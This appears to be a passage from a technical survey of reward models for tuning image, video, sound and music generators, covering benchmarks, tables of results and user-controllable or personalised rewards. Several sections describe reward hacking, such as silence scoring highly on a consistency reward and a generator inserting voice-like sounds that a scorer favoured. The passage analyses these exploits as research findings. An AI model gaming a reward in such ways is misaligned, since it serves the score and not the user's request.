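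The benefit was smaller when the reward model was used to tune generators. Wang and colleagues used two reward models to pick the winners for DPO on SDXL, one trained on images alone and the other on all the data. The image-only model achieved about 80% of the full model's gain in PickScore and ImageReward, and just under half of its gain in HPSv2. All three judges are image preference models, so this comparison is weak evidence about prompt compliance. When the full model picked the winners for tuning T2V-Turbo, VBench's quality score rose from 82.7 to 84.1, but its semantic score rose only from 73.9 to 74.1.

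*Omni-Reward* builds a reward model that covers more media by training MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accepts text, images, video and sound, on 317,000 preference pairs. The pairs covered written answers, answers about images, generated images and generated videos, but not sound, 3D objects or edited images. The last column averages the scores of all the models on the benchmark that could do each task.

| Task | In the training data? | Before training | After training | Average of all models |
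|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images | Yes | 58.5% | 67.1% | 64.6% |
| Generated videos | Yes | 61.2% | 72.8% | 66.6% |
| 3D objects | No | 54.9% | 77.7% | 63.5% |
| Edited images | No | 48.8% | 65.7% | 58.1% |
| Generated sound | No | 54.8% | 66.4% | 52.6% |

Accuracy rose most on 3D objects, although the training data contained none. Further training runs suggest that this gain came from the generated images and videos in the training data. A version trained only on these judged 3D objects almost as well as the full model, while versions trained on written answers did much worse. This makes sense because the model receives a 3D object as a set of pictures.

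For sound, by contrast, training on generated images and videos helped less than training on answers about images, and about as much as training on text alone. The network that processes sound stayed fixed during training, so the model probably learned to compare two outputs against a criterion rather than anything about sound itself. It still got a third of the sound pairs wrong, which leaves many errors for a generator to exploit.

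Sound is the weakest medium overall. The average model does little better than guessing on it, and only seven of the models tested accept sound. Edited images are the next weakest, while models average 78.4% on written answers.

### Sound generators

Researchers began using preference tuning for audio soon after it was adopted for images. MusicRL (2024) used human comparisons to tune a model that generates music one token at a time. Human labels are expensive, and comparing two clips takes longer than comparing two pictures. Tango 2 and TangoFlux, also from 2024, instead used CLAP to pick the preferred clips, then trained on those preferences with DPO. CLAP is the audio counterpart of CLIP and measures how closely a recording matches a caption.

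CLAP shares CLIP's weakness with word order, so for the prompt "a dog barks, then a car starts" it may score a recording with the car first nearly as high as one in the right order. *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLAP with a checker reward much like VQAScore. It gave each recording to Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that accepts sound, asked whether the recording contained the sound events described in the prompt, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward.

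Li and colleagues tuned Resonate, a 470-million-parameter sound generator, with Flow-GRPO. The method needed almost no changes. They used the same group size as the image experiments, 24, and got their best result at the same noise level, 0.7.

| Version of Resonate | Prompt match (Qwen3-Omni) | Prompt match (CLAP) | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.92 |
| Further training on captioned recordings | 0.675 | 0.461 | 5.76 |
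| DPO | 0.676 | 0.462 | 5.92 |
| Flow-GRPO with a CLAP reward | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.06 |
| Flow-GRPO with the Qwen2.5-Omni reward | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.06 |

As with images, Flow-GRPO improved prompt match far more than DPO did. Most of the improvement came from the tuning method rather than the new reward, since Flow-GRPO with CLAP produced about 70% of the gain on the Qwen3-Omni measure. Production quality also rose, although neither reward measures it directly.

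Li and colleagues used one model for training and another for testing to reduce the risk of reward hacking. Both models belong to the Qwen family and may share mistakes, so the smaller rise in the CLAP score provides independent evidence of improvement. Ten audio experts also rated ten clips from each model. On a five-point scale, the average score for relevance to the prompt rose from 3.37 to 3.83, and overall quality rose from 3.44 to 3.86. Ten clips are too few to show which kinds of request improved.

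The paper says little about reward hacking beyond warning that too much random noise during training can easily lead to it. Many of the test prompts specify an order of events, but the reward comes from asking a model only whether the recording contains the events described. The model could reasonably answer "yes" even when they occur in the wrong order.

### Music and the search for a steady beat

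Music is harder to check because a good piece needs more than the right instruments. *MR-FLOWDPO* (Ziv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tuned two music generators with three rewards: CLAP for how well the music matches the prompt, a predictor of production quality, and a new score for musical consistency.

The consistency score comes from HuBERT, a network that learns to fill in missing stretches of audio. The researchers retrained it on music and grouped its internal features into 1,024 recurring types of sound. For each moment t in a recording, HuBERT gives a probability to each type c, and the score is

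consistency = average over t of the largest ln p(c | recording, t)

The score is high when every moment clearly belongs to a familiar type, but silence and noise can also score very highly. Ziv and colleagues noticed this and discarded recordings with extreme scores before training. Silence can score well on this reward despite being empty, just as a still clip can score well on a reward that rates video frames.

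The researchers also required the winner of each pair to beat the loser on all three rewards, and by a wide margin on at least one. This prevents a recording from winning on polish while matching the prompt less well. The final dataset had 90,000 pairs. During training, the prompts also included the winner's three scores. When generating music, the researchers put exceptionally high scores in the prompt.

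They then tested the models on MusicCaps, a public set of music descriptions. Tempo variation measures how much the estimated speed changes during a clip. The last column shows how far a model's outputs, as a group, are from a collection of real music.

| Model | Production quality | Prompt match (CLAP) | Tempo variation | Distance from real music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before | 7.08 | 0.29 | 9.09 | 2.70 |
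| Smaller model, after | 8.10 | 0.28 | 7.57 | 6.47 |
| Larger model, before | 7.13 | 0.29 | 8.01 | 4.96 |
| Larger model, after | 8.26 | 0.27 | 6.11 | 11.26 |

Quality and rhythmic steadiness improved, but the CLAP score fell slightly and the distance from real music more than doubled. On a test set closer to the training data, the smaller model's CLAP score rose from 0.33 to 0.37, but its distance from real music also increased.

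Listeners mostly preferred the tuned versions. For the smaller model, their net preference for the tuned version (wins minus losses) was 25 percentage points overall and 24 for match to the prompt. For the larger model, it was 43 points for audio quality but only 2 for match to the prompt, too small to distinguish from zero.

For the listening test, Ziv and colleagues removed prompts that mentioned low-quality audio, which are the requests most likely to conflict with the rewards. The results therefore can't show what happens when a user asks for a crackling old recording. The automatic tests used all of MusicCaps, including those prompts. If the tuned models gave everything a clean studio sound, that could explain part of both the drop in CLAP score and the distance from real music. A reward for steadiness could cause a similar problem for a user who wants the tempo to drift.

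The choice of rewards mattered here as it did for video. Training the smaller model on CLAP alone raised its CLAP score the most, to 0.38, but made the rhythm less steady. Adding the consistency reward reduced tempo variation from 8.06 to 6.00.

### A reward model for musical taste

CMI-RewardBench presents a benchmark for music reward models and a new reward model. The model can take lyrics and a reference recording as well as the prompt, and it scores prompt match and quality separately. Its training data included about 6,600 human comparisons and 110,000 labels from language models.

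*TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler scorer that uses about 17,500 human-rated pairs and no machine labels. The scorer adds a small scoring network to existing sound and text encoders. On pairs from outside its training sources, its accuracy is within 2 percentage points of the CMI model's.

TuneJury agrees with people on 70.9% of held-out pairs. Its accuracy is about 97% when the two scores are far apart, but no better than guessing when they are very close. That is a concern for group-relative tuning, which can turn tiny differences between outputs into full-sized updates. TuneJury scores silence and noise well below real music, so it avoids the flaw in the consistency reward.

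It is less clear that TuneJury measures how well music follows a prompt. About a quarter of its training pairs come from datasets whose raters never saw the prompts or whose prompts are unavailable. Kim and colleagues tried to isolate prompt match by subtracting TuneJury's score without the prompt from its score with the prompt, but the difference didn't reproduce people's ratings of prompt match. A generator tuned on TuneJury could therefore make more likeable music without following prompts any better.

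Kim and colleagues raised the TuneJury scores of two generators by adjusting their starting noise. TangoFlux's output, which had a low score at first, also became more similar to real music and matched its prompts better. Stable Audio Open Small started with a higher score and got worse on both measures. Fine-tuning another generator on its own best-scoring outputs led to a similar trade-off between the TuneJury score and similarity to real music. Weak and strong image generators differed in a similar way when tuned on HPSv2.1.

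## Letting the user set what the reward favours

Tuning a generator on a composite reward builds in the developer's weighting of the reward's parts. A user who wants a different balance between looks and prompt match can only ask for it in the prompt, and the tuning may override that request. Two people who type the same words also get the same balance, even if one is designing a perfume advert and the other a crime novel cover. To serve both, the developer would have to tune a second generator or give users some control over the reward.

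### Criteria that change with the prompt

One option keeps a single tuned generator but lets each prompt determine what the reward looks for. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, built UnifiedReward-Flex, a vision-language model that compares two images or clips in three steps:

1. Start from three fixed headings, which for images are match to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics.
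2. Write detailed criteria under each heading to suit the prompt, and add a heading if necessary. For a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin (a mythical animal), it added "Narrative & Interaction".
3. Pick a winner under each heading, then an overall winner.

The researchers first trained the model to imitate 90,000 comparisons written by GPT-5.2. They then sampled two comparisons from it for each pair in a new set and used DPO to favour the one that matched the human verdict. If both matched, GPT-5.2 chose the one with the better reasoning.

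They used the result to tune FLUX, alongside other rewards:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 59.4 | 62.2 | 48.6 | – |
| HPSv3 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 46.5 | 103 |
| UnifiedReward-Think (fixed checklist) | 68.9 | 68.2 | 50.1 | 124 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 74.0 | 69.6 | 51.4 | 143 |

The training prompts came from UniGenBench's collection, so GenEval and T2I-CompBench are fairer tests. On those two, UnifiedReward-Think, which reasons through the same checklist for every prompt, already accounted for most of the lead over HPSv3. Adapting the criteria to each prompt added only 1.4 points on GenEval and 1.3 on T2I-CompBench, and each step took 15% longer.

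Calling this "personalized" is generous, because the reward model receives the prompt and the pictures but nothing about the user. The perfume advertiser and the crime publisher would still get the same criteria. The finished generator also gives users no new control.

### The reward level as an input

A generator can instead learn what images at every reward level look like, so the user can choose the level. In *MIRO*, Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2025) did this with seven rewards, including an aesthetic score, HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and VQAScore. They scored 16 million training images on each reward and sorted the scores into levels with equal numbers of images. They then trained the generator with the ordinary flow-matching loss, giving it each image's seven levels along with its caption.

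Nothing in that loss pushes the generator towards high scores. A murky photograph stays in the training set, labelled as one that scores badly for aesthetics. To generate a picture, the program combines two predictions:

direction = (1 + ω) · v(levels to aim for) − ω · v(levels to avoid)

where v is the network's prediction and ω sets the strength. By default, it aims for the top level of every reward and avoids the bottom.

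The default, which sets every reward target to its maximum, isn't the best setting for following prompts. With it, the strongest version scored 67.7 on GenEval. Lowering only the aesthetic target, from 1 to 0.625, raised the GenEval score to 74.9 but reduced the aesthetic score from 6.28 to 5.24. Users can change the target for each image.

The dials don't act independently, though. Turning up the aesthetic dial also raised HPSv2 and PickScore, as expected, since all three reward similar pictures. Equal-sized levels also don't guarantee examples of every combination, so pictures with a top score for prompt match and a bottom score for aesthetics could still be rare in training.

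Scoring the images took 369 hours on high-end graphics processors, about a quarter of the processing time needed to prepare the data. The larger drawback is that the method is part of the generator's original training. Adding it for only the last 10% of training gave nearly the same GenEval score as using it throughout (56 against 57), but a lower ImageReward score (0.88 against 1.06).

These results all come from a small generator, with 0.36 billion parameters, whose 256-pixel images were scored automatically. *How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025), which shares authors with MIRO, tried the method on a narrower training set. The method raised the GenEval score by 5 points, a smaller gain than MIRO reported, and a simple way of mixing training images raised it more.

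### A dial that stopped working

In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a single control, the score from their music reward model, TuneJury. They scored about 535,000 ten-second clips and trained a 120-million-parameter generator to take each clip's score as an input.

After this first stage, the dial could raise or lower the music's score somewhat, but it couldn't produce a requested score, especially one that was rare in training. Turning it from 0 to 2 steadily raised the output's average TuneJury score from 0.16 to 0.47. A setting of 2 was meant to produce music that scores 2, but the result was below the training clips' average of 0.62. Only 5% of training clips scored above 1.46, and none scored above 2.76. Past a setting of 3, the score no longer followed the same trend, and the output moved further from real music.

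Kim and colleagues then tuned the generator further. They produced about 630 clips, added the best 64 to the training data with extra weight, and finished with a short round of DPO. The output now scored 0.54 with the dial at 0, and moving the dial anywhere from 0 to 6 changed the score by less than 0.05. The higher baseline suited the researchers' aim of winning a competition, but the extra tuning had again taken the choice away from users. The researchers didn't test negative settings, so users may still have had some ability to lower the score.

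Conditioning on a reward also preserves the reward's flaws. TuneJury tended to rate full recordings higher if they contained singing, and when the generator was trained with those scores, it inserted voice-like sounds into instrumental music. Scoring only the instrumental part reduced this. The whole pipeline took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, so testing the idea at this scale takes little compute.

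### A grainy, sombre portrait

In this invented example, a user asks for "a grainy, sombre portrait of an old fisherman" and the base model produces three kinds of picture. The last two columns show how often pictures of each kind score at a given level for beauty and at the top level for prompt match.

| Kind of picture | Share of base model's output | Fixed reward | Beauty: low / middle / top | Prompt match: top |
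|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy and sombre | 40% | 1 | 50% / 40% / 10% | 80% |
| Clean and bright | 40% | 2 | 5% / 35% / 60% | 20% |
| Botched | 20% | −1 | 90% / 10% / 0% | 20% |

The fixed reward favours the clean, bright picture, as it did with the fairground album cover. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5, the ideal tuned model's shares are the original shares multiplied by e^(reward/0.5) and rescaled to add up to 100%.

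A reward-conditioned model multiplies each share by how often that kind of picture has the requested scores. With prompt match at the top and beauty in the middle, the grainy pictures get 40 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 12.8, the bright ones 2.8 and the botched ones 0.4. (This treats the two scores as independent within each kind.)

| Generator | Grainy and sombre | Clean and bright | Botched |
|---|---|---|---|
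| Base model | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Tuned on the fixed reward | 12% | 88% | 0.1% |
| Conditioned: top match, top beauty | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Conditioned: top match, middle beauty | 80% | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Conditioned: top match, low beauty | 80% | 2% | 18% |

The fixed-reward model nearly always puts the fisherman in flattering studio light. The conditioned model does better, but it still gets most of the pictures wrong with both dials at maximum, so a user who never adjusts them benefits much less. Turning the beauty dial all the way down doesn't solve this, because low-scoring pictures include failures as well as deliberately gloomy images, and the dial has no setting specifically for grain.

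### Separate sliders

More specific controls avoid some of that confusion. In *AttriCtrl*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) added sliders from 0 to 1 to FLUX for brightness, detail, realism and safety. They measured each attribute in existing images, then trained a small network to turn a slider value into extra tokens that accompany the prompt. The method leaves FLUX frozen and needs no preference labels, but each attribute needs its own network, which took 200,000 steps to train in these experiments.

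Brightness is the average brightness of the pixels. Realism is how much closer CLIP places an image to a description of a photograph than to a description of a cartoon or painting. Detail is the entropy of the image's grey levels, which is high when the image uses many shades about equally often.

Chen and colleagues used 5,440 prompts to test how closely the results matched the slider setting. They gave the comparison model the same number in the prompt text, as in "detail intensity: 0.7".

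| Average error | Brightness | Detail | Realism | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | 0.279 | 0.414 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| AttriCtrl | 0.206 | 0.360 | 0.251 | 0.300 |

The sliders were more accurate than the prompt on all four scales, but their errors are still large. If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a generator that always landed on 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25. Only the brightness slider's error is clearly lower than that. FLUX's pictures may cluster near one end of the other scales, in which case a slider could move a picture in the right direction and still miss the target.

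People could see the change. Ten participants compared image sequences made with rising settings and chose AttriCtrl's as the most natural and coherent progression 85.7% of the time. The direction of change probably matters more than the exact value to a user who adjusts a slider until the picture looks right.

To help the sliders reach rare values, the researchers divided each attribute's range into ten bins and trained on 10,000 samples from each, repeating images where a bin had too few. Repetition stops common values from dominating training, but it doesn't add new examples of very dark or very plain pictures.

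The controls overlap here too. Chen and colleagues saw detail increase somewhat when they raised realism. Brightness and detail must also conflict at the dark end, because a nearly black picture uses few shades of grey and so has low entropy. For the fisherman, the brightness slider can darken the picture, but the detail slider can't reliably add grain, because its score depends on the spread of shades and not on where they are. A smooth fade from black to white can score as high as a field of film grain.

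### Learning one person's taste

Few users will want to set sliders for every picture, and many can't describe what they like. A personal reward is meant to reflect their preferences, as inferred from their past choices.

*Personalize at Test Time* starts by reducing about 512 visual attributes, such as art style and mood, to 50 dimensions. A scoring network rates each picture on all 50, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of the ratings:

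personal reward = (G + b) · ratings

G holds the weights that describe people in general, and b holds how this user's weights differ from those. The fit uses the Bradley-Terry model and penalises large values of b, so the reward reflects average taste for a user with no recorded choices and stays close to it for a user with a dozen.

For Pick-a-Pic users with 31 to 60 training pairs, the personal reward predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.3% for one set of weights shared by everyone. The program keeps the generator frozen and adjusts each picture's starting noise to raise the personal reward, which takes extra computation for every picture. The personalised pictures won 63.0% of comparisons with ordinary ones. The users are known only by anonymous identifiers in a 2023 dataset, so they presumably didn't judge these comparisons themselves.

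Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with 15 people rating each image. Their predictor builds a new user's profile by comparing up to 25 of that person's ratings with those of existing users and blending the profiles of the most similar ones. For new users, it ordered pairs of images correctly 66.3% of the time, against 64.3% for HPSv3, which uses no information about the user. It led HPSv3 by only a quarter of a point at predicting average opinion, so most of the 2-point gain probably comes from personalisation.

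A few dozen examples therefore seem enough to improve on average taste, but by a small to modest amount. *Premier* (2026), which learns a numerical profile of each user and feeds it to FLUX, had 40 to 80 preference examples per person.

Profiles of this kind can also feed an adapter, a small add-on that lets one generator serve many people. Lamba and colleagues' method, PPD, uses a vision-language model to turn a few of a user's choices into a profile. The generator receives the profile alongside the prompt while it trains with DPO, and can then serve new users from a few examples. This moves most of the computation back to training, which the developer does once.

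Blending model weights does not require a user profile. As Dufour and colleagues explain, Rewarded Soups (2023) tunes a separate copy of a model on each reward and averages the copies' weights in whatever proportions the user wants. For example, a user could combine 70% of a copy tuned for prompt-following with 30% of one tuned for aesthetics. The developer has to train one copy per reward, and every new mixture requires a new average.

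### When the wish and the taste disagree

Suppose the person who wants the sombre fisherman has spent months choosing bright, clean portraits. *Personalize at Test Time* derives the user's weights from those choices and applies the same weights to every prompt. Raising this user's reward could therefore brighten the portrait, much as an aesthetic reward would, though here the user's own taste would be overriding the request. The scoring network takes the prompt into account, which may soften the effect.

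Published examples from UnifiedReward-Flex show that a reward model may identify the user's stated wish without enforcing it. One prompt asked for a woman framed on the left with a soft, even glow on her face. The reward model correctly chose the picture that complied, but rated the other picture's composition as artistically better.

Another prompt asked for a clip of water being poured while the "camera remains still". In the first clip the camera moved, and in the second it stayed still but the water looked like gel. The reward model detected the movement and gave the first clip 1 and the second 9 on the camera criterion. The first clip scored higher on the other three criteria under the same heading, for a total of 23 against 17, and won both the heading and the overall comparison. A user might well prefer it, but someone who needed a fixed camera to add effects later couldn't use it.

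One safeguard is to check explicit requirements first and compare only the outputs that pass. *Omni-Reward*'s benchmark gives each pair a written criterion, which suggests how a user could state such a requirement directly. Inferred taste would then apply only where the prompt leaves a choice open. In the fisherman example, it could affect the background and crop but not the requested grain and gloom.
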